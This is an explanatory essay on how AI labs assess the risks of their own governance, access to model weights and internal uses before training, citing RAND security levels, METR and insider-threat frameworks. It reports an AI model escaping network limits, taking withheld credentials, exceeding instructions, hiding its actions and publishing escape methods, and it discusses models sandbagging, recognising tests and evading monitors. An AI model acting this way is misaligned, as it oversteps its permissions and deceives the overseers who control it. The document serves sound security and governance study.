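# How an AI lab threat-models its own governance, access and uses before training a capable model

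## What it means for a lab to threat-model itself, and why it comes before training

Threat modelling is a practice from computer security. People examine a system, ideally while they are still designing it, and write a document called a threat model, which lists what needs protecting, what could go wrong, who could cause it and what they will do about it. Companies that build frontier AI models (models about as capable as the best in existence, or more so) usually write theirs about outsiders, such as people who might steal the model or customers who might use it for crime. In a self-assessment, a lab applies the same method to its own decision procedures, access controls and plans for using the model. The natural time to do this is before training starts, because several dangers begin well before a product is released to the public. The danger of theft also remains even after a lab has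 stopped everything else.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, sets out the usual form of the exercise as four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong with it, what will we do about each problem, and did we do a good enough job?

A team threat-modelling a hospital's appointment website first draws the system: the patient's browser, the web server, the database, and a nightly backup that goes to an outside company. Then they use the drawing to look for what could go wrong. A stranger could guess another patient's booking number, the backup company could lose a disk, or a receptionist could look up a neighbour. The team picks a remedy for each, such as long random booking numbers, an encrypted backup, and a log of every lookup, with someone assigned to read it. Finally, they check that the drawing still matches the system and that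 someone built the log.

Security people call the receptionist an insider because she does not break in. At an AI lab, an insider is any person or AI agent with legitimate access to the lab's systems, including the chief executive. The Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries. It also recommends doing the analysis early and often, as the design changes, rather than producing a single finished report.

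The opening question is harder to answer for AI than it looks. In Shostack + Friends' *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, Adam Shostack separates organisations that train a model from those that only run one or call someone else's. He then sorts them by whether they use AI for attack, defence, business value or software development. The security concerns depend on the combination. Most organisations fall into one or two of these combinations, but a frontier lab falls into nearly all of them, because it trains the model, runs it, sells it, and has its own staff use it to write the lab's code and guard its systems.

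The idea that defenders should study themselves as well as their opponents is far older than computers. Its usual source is Sun Tzu, traditionally credited with a Chinese military treatise of about the fifth century BC. In the chapter on attack by stratagem in Lionel Giles's English translation, Sunzi's *The Art of War* (1910), the maxim is that "if you know the enemy and know yourself", you need not fear a hundred battles. If you know yourself but not the enemy, you will lose as often as you win, and if you know neither, you will always lose. Computer-security teaching has borrowed the maxim, and Cal State LA's *Art of War* slide quotes it in full. The phrase "know thine enemies and know thyself" is a modern paraphrase with no clear author.

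Sun Tzu covers three of the four combinations of knowing the enemy and knowing oneself. He leaves out the commander who has studied the enemy closely but has not studied himself at all. A loose English version in the quotation collection WIST (2009) adds this case and says that the commander loses every time. The missing case fits a lab that has detailed files on foreign intelligence services but no written account of which of its own staff can copy the model.

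A lab that threat-models itself asks three questions, in order: what it will use the model for, who can access it, and who decides both. Use comes first because nobody can tell whether an access right is excessive without knowing what work it serves. A researcher who studies dangerous capabilities may need a version of the model that never refuses a request, which a salesperson does not need. The question of who decides comes last because those people can change the answers to the other two. If an executive can waive the access rules alone and without a record, that executive effectively has full access, whatever the rules say.

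### What begins when

A training run is long and expensive, and there is something to steal or abuse throughout it and even before it starts. By then, a lab already has techniques and design know-how that drive progress in AI, which RAND, an American research institute, calls algorithmic insights. RAND's researchers note that a lab can gather a model's weights in one place and guard them, but its insights are spread around. Once the run begins, anyone who can alter the data or code can plant behaviour that later testers may never trigger.

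Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. RAND says a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". During training the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment, and a late checkpoint is already a capable model. Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example. Its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, says Anthropic took snapshots at various points in training and also had a "helpful only" version, which lacked the training and other safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. The version easiest to abuse therefore existed inside the company well before there was any product.

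The model's own conduct also becomes a danger during training, before anyone is using it. In the later stages of training, a model practises tasks by acting in simulated computer environments. Anthropic's staff sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of this practice and found that Mythos Preview occasionally got round network restrictions to reach the internet, where it downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. These were real breaches, although in every case the staff saw, the model used the connection only to finish its task.

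The next stage is internal use, meaning any use of the model inside the company that built it. For Mythos Preview, this began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. This time the model was improving so fast that the company held it back for 24 hours, restricted it to a small group, and ran about a dozen checks in parallel. These included a replay of a week of real coding requests and tests of whether the model would steal its own weights. The reviewers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

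The worst behaviour came afterwards, in internal use, where Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In several cases the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. When asked to prepare a piece of code for a colleague, it posted the code publicly. When asked to shut down one evaluation job, it also shut down everyone's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. On rare occasions it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic believes that the model was recklessly pursuing the user's task, with no hidden aim of its own, and that the final version is much improved. The incidents are easy to believe because they embarrass the company reporting them, but its view of the model's motives is harder for an outsider to check.

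Anthropic's later retrospective gives several reasons why the review missed these problems. The automated auditor, an AI that plays the user in invented scenarios, has difficulty simulating the very long working sessions in which they arose. Finding rare behaviour takes a great many transcripts. Holding a model back deliberately limits testing to a small group, which produces less variety than a company full of users. A 24-hour limit also pushed people towards the most blatant failures.

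Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, exactly six weeks after internal use began. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) gives 7 April as the date of both the system card and the accompanying programme, Project Glasswing. On that schedule, a lab that did all its checking just before release would have started after six weeks of wide use on its own systems.

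Even then, Anthropic released the model only to a limited number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. In September 2026, it released one model in two forms, one with stronger safeguards for everybody and one for approved users only (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Misuse by outsiders at scale begins at release and grows each time access widens. Most safety testing was developed to address that danger, although it is the last to arise.

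### Why training is harder to undo than use

In January 2025 METR, a group that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, argued that such testing focuses too much on the period just before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares AI with ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger falls on the buyer, and the same approach would work for AI if its main dangers came from customers. But a company can endanger people who never bought anything from it merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Thieves may steal the model, employees may secretly misuse it for ideological or practical reasons, or an AI agent may pursue goals nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. Testing just before release is too late to prevent harm that happens earlier.

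A METR footnote makes the point most relevant to timing, that training is "much less reversible" than public release or internal use when security is not strong. A lab can withdraw a released model, which ends the danger from customers, and it can stop using a model internally. If it regrets training a model, it can stop the run, but the weights remain on its disks and could be stolen.

The lab's option to delete the weights weakens METR's argument but doesn't defeat it. If no copy had ever left the building, deletion would put things back roughly where they were before training. But a competent theft leaves little trace, so the lab would be badly placed to know whether anyone had stolen a copy. It would also have to destroy a model it had just spent a fortune making, with competitors close behind.

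The comparison is also weak on the other side, because use is less reversible than METR allows. In one test of Mythos Preview, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so, and then, unasked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, where they would remain after the session ended. If anything, this strengthens the case for early assessment, since internal use, like training, can have effects the lab cannot reverse.

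The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before the training run, and a threat model based on a wrong forecast may protect against the wrong things. METR proposes better forecasting and a rule that labs should avoid developing models their safeguards cannot handle. Forecasts are somewhat informative because capability tends to rise predictably with computing power and data, but some capabilities still come as a surprise.

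This objection is much weaker against a self-assessment than against an assessment of whether a model could help make a biological weapon. A lab can determine today, without a forecast, who can copy a checkpoint, who can approve an exception to the access rules, and whether anyone else finds out. The planned uses depend partly on how good the model turns out to be, so that part of the document needs revising as training goes on.

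Anthropic decided on its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview only after seeing how capable the model was becoming, and later concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot. A review planned before the training run would have had time for that rehearsal. It might well have missed the same incidents, because the automated auditor handles long sessions poorly, and one company's experience with one model is limited evidence. But planning early is still worthwhile if people design better, though imperfect, checks when they are not waiting to use the model.

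### How assessment before training became an accepted idea

Specialists broadly supported the idea before labs were visibly practising it. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts from AI labs, academia and civil society about what labs should do for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They contacted 92 experts, and 51 replied. One of the survey's fifty statements was that labs should conduct a risk assessment before training powerful models. Of the 51 respondents, 48 (94.1%) agreed, 40 strongly and 8 somewhat, and 3 disagreed.

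That figure is less striking in context, because the respondents agreed with almost everything. The average statement drew 85.2% support, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement. About half the respondents worked at the labs in question. Agreement was lower on whether labs should treat internal use like external release, including a risk assessment beforehand. Only 36 people answered that question, and 28 of them (77.8%) agreed. The more telling finding is that labs were already publishing extensive assessments done before release, but Schuett and colleagues could find no public information about any done before training.

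That October, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a list of possible safety practices for frontier companies. It advises them to devote resources to "pre-development risk assessments", on the grounds that a dangerous model can do harm if it leaks or is stolen. Elsewhere it also lists harm during internal use. The government said explicitly that it was describing available policies, not requiring any of them.

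In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments. The British government published the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May and had added further signatories by February 2025. In the wording reproduced by ETO (2024), a collection of AI policy documents, the companies will assess risks before deploying a model "and, as appropriate, before and during training". Because "as appropriate" applies only to training, the signatories committed to assessing a model before deployment but left themselves to decide when an earlier assessment was needed.

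What would a company show anyone if it took the earlier half seriously? Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, worked through the question and arrived at eight items that a lab could disclose to the public or to its home government before a run:

- the expected start and end dates
- the computing power it expects to use
- a description of the training data
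- the capability level it expects, and how near that comes to any risk threshold
- how it will monitor the model during training
- the location, ownership and power supply of the computers
- the physical, personnel and cyber security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

He argues that the burden would be small, since a company planning a run that expensive already has all of this information. He also argues that a statement written before the run gives outsiders something to compare with what the company later does, and this applies equally to a self-assessment. A plan written afterwards can always be made to match what the lab did. But if a lab says in March that an outside group will have eight weeks to test the model, and the group gets one, everybody can see the difference.

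Belfield's list also shows how far the idea had developed by then. Its item on security measures touches on who can access the model, but no item addresses what the lab itself will do with the model or who inside the company can order the training run to begin.

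## How assessing yourself differs from assessing an outside enemy

A security team modelling an outside attacker mostly has to estimate from what similar attackers have managed elsewhere, because it doesn't know who will attack or with what tools. For AI, the fullest example is RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, which sorts attackers by the effort they can spend, lists the ways to steal a model, and works out which defences each kind of attacker would get past. This method works much less well for a lab's own staff, managers and models than for outsiders.

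### How RAND models an attacker

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six national-security officials. Only two of the experts specialized in insider threats. With the experts' help, the researchers defined five classes of attacker, each with a set number of people, amount of time and budget. Each class has a matching security level, so a lab reaches level 3 when it can probably stop a class 3 attacker.

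| Class and level | Effort the attacker can spend | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, and insiders |
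| 4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that matter most to the most capable states |

The team then listed 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as guessing a password or finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. Others involve bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment, or an armed break-in. Most made the list because the researchers found real cases of their use. They also included some that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

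Experts scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic protections. These scores largely determine the level at which a defence first appears. If a route scores 1 for criminal gangs and 3 for intelligence agencies, the defence against it first appears at level 4. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for classes 1 to 3 but open to class 4 or 5, so a lab that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

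Level 1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible password rules. At level 3, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of defence protect the weights. Level 4 requires four layers, and level 5 requires eight layers and storage on a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 unachievable. The routes by which weights can be stolen are largely independent, so a lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer.

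The estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale, because the experts mostly agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about strong ones. Some thought that level 3 defences would stop everybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. There is also reason to expect the estimates to be too low, because counts of past attacks leave out those that are undiscovered or secret. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

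### What others have built on it

In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the parts of level 5 that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with built-in protections. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, which wants labs to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The design is a network with no outside connections. Inside it are smaller enclaves for the weights, each in a single building, with an outgoing connection so slow that nobody could send the weights through it even if the other defences failed. A lab that adopts this design may no longer be able to train a model across several sites.

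The drafters count misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but this first version has no measures specific to them and relies on the overlap with defences against states. The drafters also leave open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government help.

In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends its scheme from weights to know-how. The paper draws on a workshop with twenty experts and lists 44 attack routes. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing a secret out of a researcher in conversation, and approaching former employees. The scheme doesn't specify which secrets deserve protection or from whom, so a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

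Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' most useful finding for a self-assessment is that several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, are feasible even for class 1, the amateur with $1,000. They explain that these routes succeed mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side. They add a newer example: a company's own AI coding assistant has broad access to the code and shows restricted material to staff who have no permission to see it. A lab has to study itself to assess these threats, because the attacker needs hardly any skill.

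### Means, motive and opportunity

RAND put insiders in class 3 with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment. It acknowledges that an insider, such as a senior member of the research team, has far less money and expertise than a gang but has access. A scale that ranks people by budget is therefore a poor guide to the threat from insiders. It also has no obvious place for a chief executive who can tell the security team to stand down, although RAND's level 4 does include vetting investors and others with influence, and giving the security team the authority to resist other parts of the company.

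Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in April 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They ask whether an insider has the means to do harm, including the ability to hide it, whether the insider has a motive, and whether the access rules and monitoring would give the insider an opportunity to do it undetected. They ask the same questions about employees and AI models. The guide is for companies that must report on internal use under laws in California and New York or under the EU's code of practice.

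An engineer at the lab might use a helpful-only model to write destructive malware. Her means are her own skill plus whatever the model adds, and the lab can measure what the model adds by comparing it with publicly available models. The lab has little evidence about her motive beyond a background check, any record of broken security rules, and any concerns colleagues have reported. To assess opportunity, the lab can count the people with access to the model, check whether their sessions are recorded and monitored for unusual patterns, and see which actions need a second person's approval.

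For an AI model that writes code inside the company, means includes its scores on programming and hacking tests and its ability to work without a monitor noticing. To study motive, researchers set up "honeypots", situations that seem to give the model an unwatched chance to misbehave. They also look at past misconduct, such as early Mythos Preview versions' attempts to hide what they had done. Opportunity covers the commands the model can run, how much of its code goes into live systems without human review, and what fraction of known bad actions the monitor catches.

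Delaney and colleagues expect the three kinds of argument to change in strength differently over time. "It can't" gets weaker with each more capable model. "We would catch it" is only as good as the last serious attempt to beat the controls. They think "it wouldn't want to" will eventually matter most, because a very capable model in wide use may well have the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to establish, since models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims and vetting often misses foreign agents. Delaney and colleagues therefore want evidence on all three, so that the whole argument doesn't fail if one part does.

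The scheme has two weak spots. First, its standard of proof is that internal use should add no meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems already allow. That baseline rises as public models become more dangerous, and the lab's own releases help raise it. Second, the word "undetected" fits a thief, who has to hide, but not an executive who uses the model in a harmful way that the company's rules permit, with the staff's full knowledge. To catch that case, a lab also has to ask what harm someone there could do without breaking any rule.

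### Six differences between the two kinds of assessment

A lab has to infer what outside enemies can do, but it can look up who can copy its checkpoints if it has kept the records. Those records don't show people's intentions, which are about as hard to see in a colleague as in a stranger.

Assessors have different incentives when the threat is internal. Someone who writes an alarming report about foreign spies accuses no colleagues and may win the security team a larger budget. Reporting that the head of research can single-handedly copy the weights means criticizing a person who may influence the author's career, and it may delay a training run that the whole company is waiting for. Labs are therefore likely to be harsher about enemies than about themselves.

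A lab's managers can change its definition of adequate defence, while an intelligence service can adapt to the lab's defences but can't change that definition. Managers can narrow the scope of the review, raise a threshold, or turn a frequent exception into the rule. The law leaves them room to do this. Delaney and colleagues point out that California and New York require companies to describe their risk practices and follow them, but set no minimum standard for those practices. An AI model can also interfere with an evaluation by behaving well when it recognises the test or by deliberately scoring low. If models write the lab's evaluation code, they also have some influence over the test itself.

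A lab can check its assessment of outside attacks fairly easily, because it can hire people to attempt them. RAND's security levels include mandatory external reviews from level 2 and add elite outside teams with access to the designs and code at level 3. A lab can also test for some inside threats by giving a tester an ordinary employee's account, or by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the monitors notice. But no such test can show whether the chief executive would accept a veto from the security team, because the executive would know it was a rehearsal.

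Defences against outsiders cost money and make work somewhat less convenient. Even with these defences, the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that the number of people authorised to access the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. In a self-assessment, nearly every remedy has these drawbacks, and it often restricts the people who approve the assessment, such as an executive who could no longer act alone under two-person control.

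The last difference is in what a lab can safely publish. RAND could publish its attacker classes and attack routes, but a detailed account of a lab's insider defences would help insiders get around them. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend sending it to regulators in a separate confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read whatever the lab reports. As a result, fewer people can check the part of the assessment that the lab has the least incentive to do honestly. Rules about who decides are a partial exception. A lab can publish that two named officers must approve a training run without giving a thief much help, and employees can then notice if only one of them approved it.

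For the weights, the two assessments look like this:

| | Theft by a foreign intelligence service | Copying by the lab's own people or models |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Known past operations and expert estimates | A list of accounts that can read the weights, and logs of their use |
| Bad news | Supports a request for more guards and better hardware | Names a colleague, a manager or the lab's newest model |
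| Changing the test | The thief can only adapt to it | Managers can redefine "access", and a model may recognise the test |
| Checking | Outsiders try to steal a dummy file | A tester tries to copy the dummy file from a staff account |
| Remedy | An isolated network and a guarded building | Fewer people with access, and a second approver for every export |
| Publication | The class of attacker the lab aims to stop | The approval rule, with access counts and monitoring methods for the regulator only |

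### Evidence from companies that score themselves

No one has compared AI labs' private assessments of themselves with independent ones on any scale. American defence contractors offer the nearest parallel. Those that handle sensitive but unclassified government information must meet the 110 requirements of a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. RAND's level 3 includes the same standard or an equivalent. The contractors assess themselves and give the Defense Department a score from −203 to a perfect 110.

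Contractors' average score was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. It rose to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). Over the same two years, the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% to 65%. Only 1% thought they were completely ready for certification. The 2026 figures come from a survey of 302 contractors published by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services.

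It is odd that contractors reported their best results ever but had less confidence in them, though this may be a good sign if they were learning what an auditor would ask. The Defense Department was already sceptical. According to ITG, a consultancy, it has low confidence in self-scores because contractors generate them. In an October 2024 rule, the Department of Defense (2024) explained that it had begun its certification programme in 2019 to move away from "self-attestation". Independent audits were due to become mandatory in November 2026, but the government suspended that phase in July.

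Independent assessors have found much less compliance than the scores suggest. Sera-Brynn's *Reality check* (2019) covers about fifty contractors that the firm assessed between December 2017 and February 2019, after the deadline for full compliance had passed. None met every requirement, and the average contractor had fully implemented 39% of them. Large companies averaged nearly 60%. About 91% of contractors had not set up the required multi-factor authentication, and the same share had not tested their response to a security incident. Sera-Brynn sells such assessments, which gives it a reason to find problems. But these contractors had asked for help, so the wider industry may have been worse.

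The evidence on self-scores that an auditor later checked is patchier. HCRS (2023), a company that sells help with compliance, reported in a press release that 75% of contractors claiming full compliance proved wrong, but didn't say how many the auditors examined. According to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), MORSE Corp reported a score of 104 when the true figure was −142, and paid $4.6 million to settle a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. That gap of 246 points is very large, but a case that ended in a legal settlement is hardly typical. There seems to be no official table comparing self-scores with audit scores, so while it is fairly clear that contractors tend to score themselves too high, it is not clear by how much.

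Dishonesty is only part of the explanation. One requirement is that companies control "mobile code", meaning software that moves across a network and runs on arrival. Many of Sera-Brynn's clients thought it was about mobile phones. A company that misreads a requirement can sincerely give a wrong answer. A lab can make the same mistake if it takes "access to the weights" to mean permission to download the file and overlooks the engineers who can change the code that reads it.

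*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten requirements that government assessors most often found contractors had not met. Five of the ten are things a company needs in order to know its own condition. Three of these concern logs, namely deciding which events to record, noticing when recording has failed, and reviewing the records. The other two are assessing risk periodically and scanning for weaknesses. A company without working logs is unlikely to score itself accurately, however honest it is, so a lab should check its records before it relies on them.

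The analogy with AI labs is loose. Contractors want to win contracts and labs want to start training, so both have a reason to find no problems. But a contractor that inflates its score risks prosecution, which should make it more careful than a lab writing a private memo.

### When people get used to a problem

A self-assessment can also go wrong without anyone misreading a rule or wanting a good score. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. NASA's design requirements did not allow the fuel tank to shed any foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found later that year that foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. NASA knew about this, but the shuttles kept landing safely, and managers came to see the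 foam as a maintenance problem.

The same thing could easily happen with access rules. Suppose an engineer copies a checkpoint to an unapproved server to meet a deadline, and nothing bad happens. After the tenth time, the team may regard this as normal and tell a reviewer that nothing unusual has occurred. It helps to keep the original rule in the threat model and count the exceptions against it. If the lab wants to change the rule, it should do so openly and give a reason.

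Another remedy is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, where he wrote that this kind of imagining improves people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%. That overstates the 1989 experiments behind the claim, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which studied how many explanations people produced and of what kind, but not whether the explanations were right. Treating the outcome as certain changed people's explanations, while placing it in the past or the future mattered little.

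Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but the result doesn't show that they found the plan's real faults, and one of the experimenters had invented the method. The best argument for a premortem is that it takes little effort and gives junior staff permission to predict trouble. Delaney and colleagues similarly ask for a written statement of the strongest counterarguments to the lab's own conclusion, and note that such adversarial self-assessment is common in nuclear and aviation safety.

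### What only insiders can supply

RAND's researchers want outsiders more involved in threat modelling, but still think organisations are right to develop their own threat models, because there is "significant context and information that they cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". For example, an outside reviewer with a few weeks may never hear about the old server where a team keeps spare copies of its checkpoints. The researchers object to a process that is only internal, because one security team's peculiar view of the risks could then have consequences far beyond the company.

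Outside checkers also make mistakes. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed 16 audits of defence contractors' costs by non-federal auditors and found that 11 did not meet auditing standards. In eight, the auditors had too little evidence to fully support their conclusions. The inspectors had picked audits that looked lenient, so the failure rate among all such audits is probably lower. These were also financial audits, which are a more established practice than reviewing an AI company's governance.

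The best argument for self-assessment may come from Sera-Brynn's otherwise gloomy account, which says that contractors' IT staff usually welcomed the assessors' findings because they matched what the staff already suspected. The firm blamed the problems on a lack of money and people to fix them. The people who ran the systems in those companies knew about the problems, but it was difficult to get that knowledge to the people who controlled the budget. A lab can question the engineers who administer the checkpoints, record their answers before a manager edits them, and let them answer anonymously. Those engineers are also the only people who know what the lab actually uses its models for.

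## Writing down what the lab will use the model for

A self-assessment starts with those engineers because its first document lists everything the lab means to do with the model. The lab should write this use inventory before the training run begins, and it should cover every version of the model that will exist: the checkpoints someone plans to try out, the helpful-only version, and the finished model that staff will use. Customer uses belong on the list too, though labs already think hard about those.

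Each use gets a row, which records who the users are, which tools and permissions the model will have, what work will depend on it, and who could stop it. Part of an inventory for an invented lab might look like this:

| Planned use | Users | Model's tools and permissions | Work that depends on it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a mid-training checkpoint on old coding tasks | Eight people on the training team | A sealed test computer with no internet | The decision to continue the run | Head of training |
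| Testing a helpful-only version for dangerous biology knowledge | Four evaluators | None, text only | The safety report | Head of safety |
| Writing and running code | 900 engineers | Code store, computing cluster, staff messages | Most of the lab's software | Chief technology officer |
| Generating training data for the next model | Twenty people on the data team | Can add to the training data | The next model | Nobody named |
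| Advising executives on strategy | Six executives | Company documents and email | Board papers | Nobody named |

The most useful parts of the table are the gaps in the last column and the coding row, where someone has the authority to stop the use but would halt the whole company by doing so. The lab can prepare for that now, for example by keeping an older model ready as a substitute, because preparing will be much harder once 900 people can't work without the new model.

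The executives' row is the easiest to forget, because their use of the model looks like ordinary chat. But a model that helps draft board papers has some influence over the company, and nobody reviews its advice the way they would review its code.

### Privileged access and privileged application

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It describes two ways this differs from selling the system, which help with sorting the rows. Privileged access means that people or other AI systems inside the company can reach the internal system, which may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the version outsiders get. Privileged application means using the system for high-value work, above all automating the company's own AI research.

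In the invented lab, the four evaluators have privileged access because they can talk to a helpful-only version of the model, which no customer can do. Their use isn't a privileged application, since they only ask it questions. The coding agents are a privileged application because their code may end up training the next model. Any row in the inventory that combines privileged access with a privileged application, such as a helpful-only version with permission to change the training code, should alarm whoever reads it.

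Because of the word "exclusively", Apollo's definition leaves out a model that a lab sells to the public and also uses to edit its training code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines internal deployment by the task. A model counts if it does work that materially shapes the lab's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core systems. That suits an inventory better, but it could miss an employee's private use of a helpful-only checkpoint for something unrelated to research. The safest rule is to list a use if either definition covers it.

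Stix and colleagues also recommend that labs adopt internal usage policies, which set out who can access and use the most advanced systems and under what conditions. They propose tiers of access based on necessity and, potentially, security clearance. Labs would also test models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) before internal use starts, and enforce the policy through monitoring and human review.

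At the invented lab, the bottom tier might let all staff use the finished model with its normal safeguards. A middle tier would let named engineers connect it to the computing cluster, and the top tier would let named evaluators use the helpful-only version for one project, with an end date. The lab can then judge whether someone needs a tier by asking whether their task would fail with the version one tier down. It would fail for evaluators measuring what a thief could get out of the model, but usually not for an engineer who finds the refusals annoying.

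### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

The inventory describes uses of a model the lab has not yet trained, so it has to guess how capable the model will be. Labs have several methods for doing this, and they work best together.

One method is to train a series of small models with the planned recipe, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the curve to the full run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance this way, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The method works well for a broad average, such as how accurately the model predicts text, but it is much worse at predicting whether the model will be able to break into a server.

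The lab can also look at which tasks staff gave its previous model and where that model failed. If it wrote good code but lost track of what it was doing after a day's work, the lab should plan for a successor that can work coherently for longer.

The remaining method is to extend a trend line across many models. This is hard because models soon ace any given test, and the next test uses a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 could have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. METR avoided this problem by rating tasks by how long they take a human expert, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

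According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do tasks that take 3 hours. Those two points imply a doubling roughly every five months. Extending that trend in August 2025 would have predicted a model that could handle tasks of about six and a half hours by February 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours. These figures are less precise than they look, because METR's usual standard is success about half the time, and few test tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models.

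The forecast was the right order of magnitude but too low by a factor of nearly two. Recent errors have also tended to be underestimates. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) projected that AI agents might manage week-long tasks by early 2027. If the length of task they can manage doubles every three to five months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a 40-hour week in the second half of 2026.

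So a lab can put some trust in a forecast of general ability a few months ahead, but it should put little in a forecast of any particular skill, and it should expect to miss when a trend changes. As a precaution, it can fill in the inventory twice, once for the expected model and once for the model the trend line predicts a year later, and mark the rows that differ. For example, the later model's coding agents might work unsupervised for days, or its biology tests might need a locked room. As checkpoints arrive, the lab can see which version of the inventory fits the model it is training.

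### A threshold that Anthropic met on expectation

Anthropic has shown how a lab can act on a forecast. Its safety framework (a published policy on severe risks), the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

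In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this point, and it invited METR to investigate the claim. METR's researchers had 11 weeks, about 15 interviews with key staff, and internal data that included test scores for unreleased models. They published their findings on 5 November, and thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length. The researchers estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

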